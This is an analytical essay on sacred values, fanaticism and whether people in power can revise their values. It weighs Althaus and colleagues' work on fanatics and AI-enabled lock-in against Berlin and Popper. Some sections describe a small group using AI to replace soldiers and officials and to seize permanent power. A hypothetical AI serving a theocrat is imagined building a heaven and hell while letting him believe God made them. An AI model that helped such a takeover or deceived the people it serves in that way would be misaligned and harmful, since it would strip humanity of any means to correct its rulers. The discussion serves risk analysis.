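# Sacred values, ideological fanaticism and whether people in power stay open to changing their minds

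## What sacred values, fanaticism and openness to revision mean

A sacred value is a value that a person or community refuses to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. Parents commonly treat their children's lives this way, and believers their holy places. Political movements have treated the nation, the race and the revolution as sacred too. Some of those movements came to rule states, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and it then mattered a great deal whether their leaders could still change their minds.

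The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. If a dozen people in a company or a government gained control of AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, they could do without the large numbers of willing people rulers have so far needed for that work. Some of those people have refused orders, deserted or changed sides. An *AI-enabled seizure of power* is a takeover by one person or a small group who use AI systems to replace them. If no rival could later remove the new rulers, the result would be *lock-in*, a state in which one set of values or rulers controls the future and nobody can displace it.

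Suppose the dozen are convinced that the followers of some religion deserve to suffer. While voters, generals or rivals can still remove them, that conviction may do terrible damage for some years. After lock-in it lasts until the members themselves come to see it as wrong, if they ever do. One hope for such a future is *preference idealization*, which means acting on what a person would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, instead of what they want now. It would achieve little with rulers who regard reflection on their values as betrayal. (Openness carries a risk of its own, since a group that starts out with decent values might talk itself into worse ones.)

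How open people in power are to changing their minds depends heavily on whether they are believers or opportunists. A *committed believer* pursues power for the sake of an ideology and would bear personal loss for it. An *opportunist* uses an ideology because it helps them gain or keep power. The two can give identical speeches for decades. They differ visibly only when the ideology becomes a liability, because the opportunist drops it while the believer keeps it despite the personal loss. An opportunist's doctrine should therefore be fairly easy to change, though their attachment to power may not be. Many real politicians are presumably a mixture of the two.

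### Sacred values

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that parents asked how much money their child is worth find the question morally offensive as well as hard to answer. Part of the difficulty is unfamiliarity, because nobody has practice in converting children into dollars, but people also make unfamiliar comparisons in shops without feeling any shame. Fiske and Tetlock explain the rest with "constitutive incommensurability", an idea from moral philosophy, in particular from Joseph Raz. Two values are incommensurable in this sense when people believe that weighing one against the other already damages it, or in Fiske and Tetlock's phrase, "to compare is to destroy." A parent who named any price would show that they did not relate to the child as a parent should.

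A *taboo trade-off* exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good. In a *tragic trade-off*, both sides are sacred, as when a parent has two sick children and enough medicine for only one. The choice may haunt the parent, but making it does not mean they are unfit to be a parent.

Most psychologists start from the definition in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). It calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as having infinite or transcendental significance that rules out comparisons and trade-offs with ordinary values. Sacred values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality for liberals and social democrats, and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. The paper also warns that the definition describes what people declare, which may be quite different from what they choose. For example, a parent who would never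 put a price on a child might still drive the child along an icy road to save an hour. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade-off they would call outrageous once someone has redescribed it as routine or tragic.

Unlike a sacred value, a strong preference can give way to a good enough offer. Someone who turns down one million dollars for the family house but accepts ten million had a strong preference for keeping it. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas illustrates the distinction in *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment* with two views of human life. For Peter Singer, life outweighs many competing concerns but can still be weighed against them, whereas Pope John Paul II held life sacred, calling innocent human life absolutely inviolable.

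Rules with exceptions are different again. Most people think lying is wrong but that one may lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, because the harm of telling the truth is great enough to override the rule. The Catholic teaching also has limits, since it covers only the direct and voluntary killing of innocent people. Those limits define which killings the prohibition covers, without setting a point at which other considerations override it.

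Of these related concepts, moral conviction is the hardest to distinguish from sacred values. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, use the term for attitudes that people see as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. People experience these attitudes as universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. According to the review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, moral convictions also resist cost-benefit analysis, which makes them similar to sacred values. The difference is that researchers identify a moral conviction by asking why a person holds a position, and a sacred value by asking what the person would exchange for it. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some investigators measure sacredness with a single question about whether the respondent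 would compromise the value for material benefits. A vegetarian, for example, can hold a moral conviction that eating meat is wrong for everyone and still be willing to bargain, by accepting a subsidy deal that halves meat consumption.

*Moral and religious convictions* argues that people who take a political position on religious grounds tend to rely on their faith's leaders or texts, while people with a moral conviction hold it regardless of what authorities or peers think. If that is right, a sacred value that rests on an authority might change if the authority changes position, but this would not change a value that rests on the person's own sense of right and wrong.

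In *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (2024), Katsafanas defines sacred values more strictly than the psychologists do. A sacred value must be inviolable (no amount of an ordinary good justifies giving it up), incontestable (even contemplating most such trades is forbidden) and "dialectically invulnerable", meaning that the person may examine objections and run thought experiments but does not stake the commitment on how they turn out. The last condition is reasonable for a philosopher of commitment, but awkward for anyone who wants to know whether sacred values can change, because it settles by definition that argument cannot change them. It seems better to define sacred values by the refusal to trade and then investigate whether they resist argument. Even on Katsafanas's definition, the invulnerability extends only to reasoning, so grief, new friends or exhaustion might still end the commitment.

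### Fanaticism

Locke, Shaftesbury, Kant and other Enlightenment writers thought of the fanatic as someone with an unwavering ideal, a refusal to expose it to rational criticism, and some non-rational sanction for it such as a private revelation. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, replies that this describes a "true believer" and that a true believer may be perfectly tolerant and peaceful. He proposes that a person is fanatical to the extent that four things hold:

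1. The person has one or more sacred values.
2. The person needs to treat a value as sacred in order to preserve their own identity.
3. The person takes the value's status to be under threat when it lacks wide acceptance.
4. The person identifies with a group whose members define it by their shared commitment to the value.

Most of the harm comes from fanatics' need to protect their identity and their sense of being threatened. When someone disagrees with them, they see it as an attack on the value and, because their sense of self depends on that value, on themselves, so they become hostile. Katsafanas gives the example of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 after circulating a 1,518-page manifesto on the dangers he believed Islam, feminism and multiculturalism posed to the nation. Tietjen (2023), in *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities*, gives a similar definition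 and adds that fanatics are hostile to doubters in their own group and to their own doubts, as well as to outsiders.

Katsafanas uses the term "devotion" for what remains of fanaticism without the exaggerated sense of threat. A devoted environmentalist, unlike a fanatical one, can accept that other people reasonably give their lives to other causes. In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Katsafanas argues that a life of sustained, meaningful commitment depends on holding some things sacred, which is an argument against wishing for rulers who hold nothing sacred. But by his definition, devoted people are as unmoved by argument as fanatics. They differ in how they treat people who disagree. A devoted ruler might never be persuaded of anything important, yet still leave critics alive, free and able to succeed him.

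Other philosophers explain what is wrong with fanaticism differently. Quassim Cassam requires the fanatic's ideals to be "perverted", and Heather Battaly counts any sufficiently obsessive passion as fanaticism, whether for abolishing slavery or for a baseball team. The test case is John Brown, an American abolitionist whose cause was just, but who killed five supporters of slavery with the help of his sons in 1856 and led a raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry in 1859 in which 18 people died. Katsafanas objects to Cassam that two people with identical psychologies should not differ in fanaticism merely because one of them picked a better cause, any more than they would differ in stubbornness. He objects to Battaly that her conditions would count a starving man's interest in food as fanaticism. His focus on psychology is more useful for asking whether rulers can be corrected, since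 rulers with admirable aims may also be impossible to correct. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge which threats are exaggerated, and an abolitionist in the 1850s had real enemies.

Writers on political violence often use a simpler notion, *ideological fanaticism*, which means serving an ideology with a combination of dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy group and readiness to use any means. Psychologists use the term *devoted actor* for someone whose sacred values have fused with group identity and who will kill or die for those values. This differs from Katsafanas's devoted agent, who may be devoted to something harmless, such as yoga.

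Extremism means being far from what a society considers normal. White Southerners in the 1960s regarded the Freedom Riders, who rode interstate buses to challenge segregation, as extremists, but few people today would call them fanatics. Fanatics can also have aims that are not extreme. Katsafanas mentions the Earth Liberation Front, which firebombed housing in pursuit of environmental aims that many people share.

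Martin Luther King held strong convictions without being a fanatic. He was certain that segregation was wrong, went to jail repeatedly and demanded changes that much of the country thought extreme. He also rejected violence and worked with white churches and trade unions. He would not compromise on equality for Black Americans, but he negotiated with the merchants of Birmingham, Alabama, over when they would desegregate their lunch counters. He treated opponents as people he might win over, which is hard to do if you feel that their disagreement threatens your identity.

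Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for an unrelated idea. They call a theory of choice fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that one should give up the benefit for that probability of winning the prize. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion lives saves 10,000 lives in expectation (10¹³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁴), so anyone who simply maximises expected lives must choose it over saving 1,000 lives for certain. Such a person might be mild, tolerant and full of doubt. They would also trade anything for enough of something else, which is nearly the opposite of holding a value sacred.

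### Four things that can be revised

*Openness to revision* is readiness to change in response to evidence, argument or reflection. It makes little sense to say that somebody has it or lacks it without saying about what. Take a revolutionary party that wants a classless society:

- **Policy** is what the party does, such as forcing peasants onto collective farms this year.
- **Factual belief** is how it thinks the world works, for instance that collective farms will grow more grain.
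- **Doctrine** is its authoritative teaching, for instance that only the party can speak for the workers.
- **Basic values** are what it wants for its own sake, here the classless society.

People can change their policies completely without changing their basic values. The African National Congress (ANC) opposed white minority rule in South Africa for decades by petition, boycott and strike. Then Nelson Mandela co-founded an armed branch, Umkhonto we Sizwe, whose members began to attack government installations. The ANC had changed its policy and no longer believed that peaceful protest alone could succeed, but its aim was still equal rights. A ruler who stops executing people or reopens the markets may likewise have found a better way to reach the same goal, so pragmatism about means is weak evidence of openness about ends.

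Changing a factual belief can help protect a value or doctrine. Katsafanas retells an 1880 case history of Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier who killed his young daughter because he believed God had asked him to. He expected her to rise from the dead by morning. When she did not, he said it would happen on the third day, and when the third day passed, he said that a "day" in scripture has no known length. He changed his prediction each time but remained certain that he had obeyed God.

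The four are not always easy to separate. "Our race is superior" is at once a factual claim, a piece of doctrine and a judgement of worth, and refuting the factual part may or may not change the rest. Someone who gives up a belief out of fear, or whose values shift because power has made them arrogant, has not shown openness, because they changed without responding to any reason.

### A person and a regime

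A regime's policies can change without anyone in it changing their mind, because elections, coups, purges and deaths bring in new people who may want something else. After Stalin died, for example, his successors released large numbers of prisoners from the labour camps.

It follows that a regime can be more or less open than its members. Katsafanas makes a related point about fanaticism with the example of a knitting club whose members are all neo-Nazis but do nothing but knit at their meetings. The members are fanatics, but the club is not a fanatical group in any interesting sense. In his view, a group is fanatical if it promotes fanaticism in its members. By that standard, cynics could run a fanatical regime if its schools and youth leagues kept producing believers. Officials who privately doubt the doctrine may also keep it in force for years if each of them expects punishment for being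 the first to say so.

An AI-enabled seizure of power would remove many of the people who have helped replace rulers in the past, such as officers who refused to fire on crowds and ministers who plotted. Rulers would still die, but they might choose like-minded successors or leave AI systems with instructions to keep enforcing their wishes.

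## The case that fanatics in power would never correct their values

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues (2026) argue that a fanatic in power would probably not reconsider his values, even with a superintelligent AI to help him think. They call the fanatic "essentially incorrigible", but they also write that many fanatics can eventually reform, so "never" overstates their position. Still, they would not want to rely on reform once somebody's power has become permanent.

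Past regimes are some evidence for this. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and China moved from Mao's fanaticism to more pragmatic government only after his death. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the 1970s. None of these changes required the ruler to change his mind. Althaus and colleagues worry that advanced AI could block the other ways fanatical rule can end. Surveillance and automated force could crush a revolt, strong defences could deter an invasion, and life extension or a digital copy of the ruler's brain could let him rule indefinitely.

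### Certainty, hatred and violence

Althaus and colleagues break ideological fanaticism into three components, one of which is dogmatic certainty. The fanatic believes he has found an infallible authority, such as a scripture, a party or a person, and he regards doubt as evil as well as mistaken. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right", and a Khmer Rouge slogan held that the organization could not make mistakes.

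Another component is "Manichean tribalism", which divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The enemy group tends to grow. Stalin, for example, executed fellow communists who followed Trotsky, and ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. The last component is a willingness to use any means, which fanatics often justify by the perfect world they expect after victory.

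Each component is less dangerous without the others. The post imagines a "Bayesian Nazi", who treats his beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them to the evidence, so someone might still argue him out of them. A person who hates but rejects violence leaves his enemies alive, and a person without hatred has no motive for mass harm. This last claim seems too strong, because the post also attributes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward to delusional theories of agriculture. That suggests that people with certainty and power can cause deaths on an enormous scale without wanting to kill anyone.

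Certainty is also the component that matters most for correcting values, and it may affect followers and leaders differently. Followers who believed that the Führer was always right could not correct him, but Hitler could have announced the opposite doctrine the next day and they would still have thought him right. Belief in an infallible authority therefore does not by itself stop a leader from changing his mind if he is that authority. A ruler who takes his authority from a fixed text has less room to change course.

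### The historical tally

Althaus and colleagues support their warning with a list of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. They consider fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest events, and those ten account for 181 million of the deaths. They attribute the other two differently, King Leopold II's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to geopolitical competition.

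They also sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by the perpetrators' motives. Of the 253 million deaths in these events, fanatical actors accounted for 174 million (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). About 39 million deaths fall in neither group.

The authors, who write that they are not historians, coded the motives themselves. Their threshold for calling fanaticism a major driver is also low. It only has to be among the handful of most important causes, so a war can qualify even if conquest or fear of a rival mattered just as much.

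The count of eight fanatical entries out of ten depends partly on how one divides up history. The list splits the Second World War into three entries, all counted as fanatical. Merging them would leave six fanatical entries out of eight, and two smaller events would fill the empty places. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars, which killed about 6 million people when only about a billion were alive, and reduce the fanatical entries to seven. Starting before 1800 would add the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people.

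The 69% figure is harder to change. It would fall below half only if the paper had misclassified events that together caused about 48 million deaths. But the ten worst atrocities average 18 million deaths each, so three wrong judgements about very large events could be enough. Historians could reasonably disagree, for example, about how far fanaticism, rather than a desire for oil and territory, drove Japan's part in the Second World War. The paper treats four cases as beyond dispute: the Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion, a nineteenth-century Chinese uprising under a self-proclaimed messiah. It estimates that these caused more than 100 million deaths in total. A hundred million is more than half of the deaths in the ten worst atrocities, but only 38% of those on the full list.

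The tally also leaves out famines that the authors regard as accidental, including the Great Leap Forward and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. For the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, another nineteenth-century Chinese war, it includes deaths from hunger and disease because the records rarely separate these from violent deaths. These rules are a little uneven, but they don't decide the result. With both excluded famines added, the fanatical share is 65 or 66% if Mao's is counted as fanatical and about 56% if it is not.

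Althaus and colleagues leave out accidental deaths because they want to know what powerful people value for its own sake. They argue that technology should gradually eliminate famine and disease, and that what remains will depend on what the powerful want. This is sensible, but intentional killing is an imperfect guide to their ultimate values. Most soldiers in the First World War killed on purpose, but very few of their commanders wanted French or German deaths for their own sake.

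Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that mass killings since the start of the twentieth century have killed between 80 million and 200 million people. With a range that wide, a figure like 69% is more exact than the evidence allows. Eswaran's *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021) gives some independent support for the role of ideology. Using data for 1800–2020, Eswaran found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. However, Eswaran models atrocities as attempts to acquire territory, with group identity as an additional motive, and people can identify strongly with a faith or a nation without being fanatics. Some critics think imbalances of power explain the killing better than ideology does.

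Even if every entry is right, the list is weak evidence that fanatical rulers can't be corrected, though it is good evidence that they can do immense harm. It starts from atrocities and looks back at who committed them. It does not start from fanatics who gained power and count how many killed millions or how many changed their minds. Althaus and colleagues do show that some of the worst rulers were fanatics well before they ruled, which makes it less likely that power created their fanaticism. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, and Lenin advocated "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. We would learn more about correction if we also knew how many people wrote such things when young and later softened.

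### Who would create hell?

The worst outcome the post describes is endless suffering. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people hold this view to some degree, but they want to punish relatively few people and do not endorse truly extreme or permanent suffering. A fanatic may think that everyone who disagrees with him deserves unlimited punishment, and advanced AI might let him build a real hell for them. Christianity and Islam both leave it to God to condemn people to hell, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed creating one with technology. They fear that some people could misread scripture, confusedly or wilfully, to justify doing so, and that secular fanatics could want the same for traitors and counterrevolutionaries.

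To find out how many people might like the idea, they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, gave a valid age, reported answering with complete honesty and did not badly contradict themselves. (One question asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and a later one asked what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The authors dropped anyone whose two answers came to more than 110%.)

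Participants rated their agreement with three ideas on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. The others concerned wanting a system of this kind and being willing to create it. Since people may agree with such things carelessly, the authors used a conjunctive measure, which requires several consistent answers at once. A participant counted only if they

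1. agreed with the idea, at 5 or above on the scale,
2. chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and
3. said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

| Idea | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

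In Pakistan, the result depends heavily on how strict the measure is. There, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the original Pakistani sample remained after exclusions. The authors call it their least reliable sample and report inconsistent answers in the other non-Western samples too.

They also warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are notoriously unreliable, and that people who read quickly to earn more per hour may have taken the question as "are you against evil people?" They add that the translations may differ in meaning and that online samples don't represent whole populations. The British and American participants were recruited through one online platform and the rest through another. In a comparison of American users, 39% were atheist or agnostic on one platform and about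 14% on the other, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between platforms.

Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several fanatical attitudes (0.26 to 0.37), such as the view that society should enforce one's core beliefs whether or not people agree. This suggests that fanatics are more likely than others to support it.

The survey recorded what people say when they have hardly thought about the question, and reflection is supposed to improve such preferences. Nobody asked the participants to imagine one person in the hell they had endorsed, or to hear the case against it and answer again. Althaus and colleagues reply that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. This is a good reason to fear an impulsive ruler, but it doesn't show that his wish would survive reflection.

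### A billion fanatics?

Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. They count about 400 million Muslims, 200 to 250 million Christians, 50 to 400 million extreme ethno-nationalists and 5 to 50 million radical communists and other left-wing revolutionaries, then allow for overlap. They describe the result as highly uncertain.

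The estimate of how many people are fanatics probably tells us more about survey answers than about fanatics. It uses support for ideological violence as the best proxy for fanaticism, but not all of its data measures that support. The figure for American Christians is based on the 20% of adults who agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of society, a statement that does not mention violence. The Muslim figure is better supported, since it draws on surveys indicating that about 350 million people supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. Even so, someone can endorse a harsh law on a questionnaire because everyone around them does, without hating apostates or being willing to hurt one. Much of the data is also 10 to 20 years old.

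The number of fanatics matters for elections and recruitment, but lock-in depends much more on who the few people at the top are. One fanatic who controls a superintelligent AI would pose a greater risk of lock-in than a billion who never come near power. By the authors' own assessment, only three authoritarian states (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have clearly fanatical governments, and together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

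### Would idealization rescue a fanatic?

An AI that simply carries out a fanatic's present wishes is obviously dangerous, and preference idealization is meant to do better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which people would be better informed and also "more the people they wished they were." Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would help much with fanatics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

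1. Idealization works from the person's own wishes, including his wishes about what kind of person to be.
2. A fanatic may wish to be more devout, unwavering and zealous, where another person would wish to be wiser or kinder.
3. He may deny that knowing more should change his beliefs at all, since nothing can improve on the word of God.
4. He may want the world to vindicate his beliefs more than he wants to find out whether they are true.
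5. His idealized preferences might therefore be as terrible as his present ones.

Their example for the fourth premise is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted to make predictions in the Torah come true. ISIS similarly wasted resources on Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because of a prophecy that the final battle would take place there. Someone who only wanted to know whether such a prophecy was true could have waited to see.

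Some survey evidence supports the third premise. About 30% of Americans say they would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them, and more than 90% of Pakistanis say religion is always right in such conflicts. But these are mostly ordinary believers. If giving these answers made a person impossible to correct, a large part of humanity would be impossible to correct, including many people who have changed their minds about religion.

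The post then describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, sponsored terrorists around the world, and allowed guards to rape female political prisoners before execution so that they would be damned. The AI has to work out what he really wants. His whole life suggests that he values enforcing his religion above everything and cares little about evidence. To accept the truth, he would have to admit that his heroes were mostly wrong, his enemies were largely right and his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to serve his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs. It might even build a heaven and a hell and let him think that God had made them.

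But idealization involves knowing more as well as becoming the person one wishes to be, and the theocrat's cruelty depends on factual beliefs. He allows the rapes because he thinks they send women to hell. If there is no hell, or if God has no such rule, the rapes achieve nothing he wanted. Similarly, a Nazi who wants to destroy the Jews because he believes they are conspiring against Germany would lose that reason if he learned they were not. On this view, the fanatic's wish to stay devout wouldn't stop idealization from changing his values, because that wish depends on the belief that there is a God who wants his devotion.

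One reply is that hatred can outlive the beliefs that produced it. A man who spent forty years persecuting apostates may still want them to suffer after he stops believing in God. The survey offers a little support for this, since the Chinese participants, most of them atheists or agnostics, were among those most likely to want a hell. Another reply is that correcting a belief requires some standard of evidence, and fanatics reject the ordinary ones. When Charles Freeman's daughter failed to rise from the dead, he kept finding new readings of scripture. An AI that insisted on ordinary standards of evidence would go against the theocrat's own wishes about how to form beliefs.

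So a lot depends on the order of the AI's steps. If it corrects the theocrat's factual beliefs before asking what sort of person he wants to be, he may no longer want to be a zealot. But he may explain the facts away if he sees them only after the AI has made him the zealot he now wishes to be. The idea of idealization doesn't determine which order is right, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes idealization will produce good values automatically.

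The argument from pain is less convincing. Without telling the theocrat, an AI could in principle work out what he would want if he knew the truth, so nobody would have to suffer the disillusionment. The greater difficulty is that he controls the AI and would have to authorize it to act on values he now regards as heresy. He may never do that, so idealization could fail even if his idealized values would be humane.

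There might be ways to persuade a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues suggest telling fanatics that if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. A believer who is as certain as he claims should find this argument hard to reject, though he may be less certain than he claims. Yudkowsky was more hopeful, at least about terrorists who managed to build an aligned superintelligence themselves. He thought the work might require enough humility and moral caution that they would consult more than their own commandments. Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics could steal or adapt other people's technology, and that past fanatical regimes built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any wiser.

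One could instead align an AI with fixed moral principles that don't depend on its owner's wishes. That would help if reasonable people chose the principles, but not if the theocrat did, since he would choose the ones in his holy book.

### Fanatics in collective deliberation

Some philosophers hope that humanity will avoid giving any single person this much influence. They propose a *long reflection*, a period in which people think carefully about their values before taking irreversible steps. Giving every living person an equal say seems fair, and a wide range of views may make it easier to find the moral truth, or principles that most people can accept. If people still disagree, they can use *moral trade*, in which each side gives up something that matters less to it. For instance, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create a very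 happy and very wise society.

Althaus and colleagues think fanatics undermine both parts of this plan. A person who is certain of the answer believes he has nothing to learn from deliberation and wants to end it by locking in his own view. Trade is difficult because fanatics often want things that are incompatible with what others want. No shared society can satisfy both Jews and the Nazis, who want to eliminate them. Fanatics may also want unlimited resources and condemn almost every way of life except their own. A religious fanatic might regard a world full of very happy digital minds as an abomination and oppose creating it, even if its inhabitants would never bother him.

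Sacred values make this worse, because a fanatic may treat any offer as an invitation to betrayal. But that applies most clearly to taboo trade-offs, and a trade between two moral visions may look more like a tragic one. Fanatics do strike bargains when it suits them. Hitler and Stalin cooperated under their non-aggression pact for almost two years, until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. The invasion illustrates another of the post's worries, which is that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats but doubt his promises, and trade requires promises.

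Excluding fanatics is risky because somebody would have to decide who they are, and a fanatic who got that job could exclude everyone else. The long reflection cannot settle the matter, because the question is who should take part in it. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Giving each group its own territory would leave fanatics free to torment whoever lived under them, while pooling decisions would let a fanatical minority bargain for harmful concessions. They tentatively favour a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Fanatics would keep their vote and their beliefs, and the law would protect their victims even if the fanatics never changed their minds, provided that somebody else had the power to enforce it.

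## The argument that certainty about a perfect society permits unlimited coercion

Althaus and colleagues treat the fanatic's hope of a perfect world as one part of a dangerous psychology, alongside hatred and dogmatism. Isaiah Berlin and Karl Popper, two philosophers who wrote about totalitarianism after the Second World War, thought this hope was dangerous even without the hatred. If someone knew how to make everyone happy forever, almost any harm done to achieve this would seem justified. A mild and conscientious official could follow that reasoning as easily as a sadist.

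### Berlin on conflicting values

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, blames "the slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals" above all on the belief that there is a final solution in which all good things fit together. People look for this solution in a nation's past, in the future, in revelation, in science or in some thinker's mind.

For people who believe in a perfect society, once everyone agrees on that end, only the means remain in dispute, and experts can settle those as engineers would. Berlin thinks people value freedom of choice because they must so often give up one good thing for another. Nobody would have to do that in a perfect society, so freedom of choice would lose most of its point. To believers, any method of getting there sooner then seems justified. Revolutionaries have often added that even those who resist want the same ideal in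 their "real selves" but are too blind to see it. A ruler who accepts this can dismiss every complaint as blindness, so nothing his victims tell him can correct him.

Berlin replies that not all good things can exist together. Strict justice conflicts with mercy, and complete liberty for the powerful destroys the weak. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he calls the idea of a perfect whole "conceptually incoherent", so no advance in knowledge or technology could produce one.

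A utopian could concede all of this and still defend coercion. A society without war, poverty or torture would be far better than ours even if its judges still had to choose between justice and mercy, and an improvement that large is enough to make coercion look worthwhile. Berlin's claim that values do not all lie on one scale is more damaging to the utopian's case. If he is right, nobody can put a single number on the future society and weigh it against the lives lost in creating it. But he also thinks governments must find practical compromises between values, so he cannot rule out rough comparisons.

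### Popper on blueprints

Popper's 1947 address *Utopia and Violence* criticizes utopianism, the view that rational politics must begin by settling the final end, which requires a blueprint of the ideal state and a plan for reaching it. This view rests on the commonsense-sounding idea that an action is rational if it is a good means to some end. Popper objects that science cannot choose between ends. A trial can show whether collective farms grow more grain, but not whether a classless society is better than a pious one. Popper still thinks it worth arguing about ends with anyone who will listen, but he doesn't expect argument to produce agreement every time, and some people respond to arguments with violence.

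He thinks violence follows in stages:

1. Other utopians want other ends, and argument will not always reconcile them, so the planner must win them over or crush them.
2. The road is long and the aim must stay the same throughout, so he must stamp out even the memory of rival aims.
3. People's wishes change in a time of upheaval. If the planners adopted a new aim halfway, their earlier steps might turn out to have led away from it. They therefore use propaganda, censorship and force to stop anyone from reconsidering.

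The third stage matters most for whether rulers can be corrected, because here the refusal to reconsider comes from the plan rather than from anyone's personality. A planner judges everything by his present aim, including the possibility that he will later change his mind. Such a change would divert the whole effort to something he now considers worse, so he has a reason to prevent it. This holds even though, once he had changed his mind, it would be rational to switch to the new aim, since past sacrifices are gone either way.

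In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasts building a whole society from a blueprint with "piecemeal engineering", which reforms one institution at a time. The blueprint approach, he writes, "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in *The Politics of Democracy*). Such rulers discourage criticism, so they rarely hear that a measure has failed. They also change so many things at once that they can't easily tell which change caused which result. A piecemeal reformer makes smaller mistakes and can undo more of them.

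In *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, a Marxist reply to Popper, Cornforth (1968) describes Marxism as a scientific outlook that tests its ideas and policies. A party that really worked this way would escape part of Popper's criticism. But such tests mostly concern policies and factual beliefs, and it is hard to think of one that would have persuaded a communist party that it should not want a classless society.

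### The argument in symbols

The reasoning that Berlin and Popper attack needs four premises:

1. A final society of vast value is possible.
2. We know what it is.
3. Coercion makes it more likely.
4. No right limits the means we may use.

Suppose coercion raises the chance of the good society by *p*, the society has value *V*, and coercion does harm *C*. Someone who accepts the premises and maximises expected value will coerce whenever *pV* > *C*, that is, whenever *p* > *C*/*V*.

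Measured in good lives, a society worth a trillion has *V* = 10¹², and a campaign that kills a hundred million people has *C* = 10⁸. Coercion is then worthwhile if *p* exceeds 10⁸/10¹² = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. A ruler could believe that the killing had a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing and still order it, because the remaining 0.1% is ten times the required probability. If *V* were 10¹⁵, the threshold would fall to one in ten million.

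So the argument does not require certainty, and a doubter who multiplies the odds by the payoff may be as dangerous as a dogmatist. But certainty matters if the blueprint might describe something terrible. Let *r* be the chance that it is right, and suppose that a wrong one would be as bad as the right one is good. The expected gain is then *p*(2*r* − 1)*V*, which is negative whenever *r* is below one half, so someone who is only 40% sure of his doctrine should oppose a revolution based on it.

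Coercion can also forfeit a good society that gentler methods would have reached, for example by starting a civil war or putting brutal people in charge. If the chance of this is *q*, the sum becomes (*p* − *q*)*V* − *C*. With the same *V* and *C* as before:

| *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*V* − *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | +29.9 billion |
| 3% | 2% | +9.9 billion |
| 3% | 3% | −0.1 billion |
| 3% | 4% | −10.1 billion |

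When *p* equals *q*, the value of the future cancels out and only the hundred million deaths remain. When *q* is larger, the value of the future counts against coercion, and in the last row it counts a hundred times as much as the deaths. High stakes multiply the difference between *p* and *q*, including any error in estimating it, so they don't favour coercion in themselves. Nobody can estimate the effects of a revolution to within one part in ten thousand, so a ruler who wants a particular answer can get it by being slightly too optimistic.

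### Which premise each remedy attacks

One objection to the fourth premise appeals to rights. Berlin holds that a society is free only if it treats rights, and no power, as absolute. Nobody may torture people, condemn them without trial or massacre a minority because it annoys the majority. The objection needs these rights to be absolute. If violating a right merely added a penalty *K* to *C*, the ruler would coerce whenever *pV* > *C* + *K*, which would always hold for a large enough *V*.

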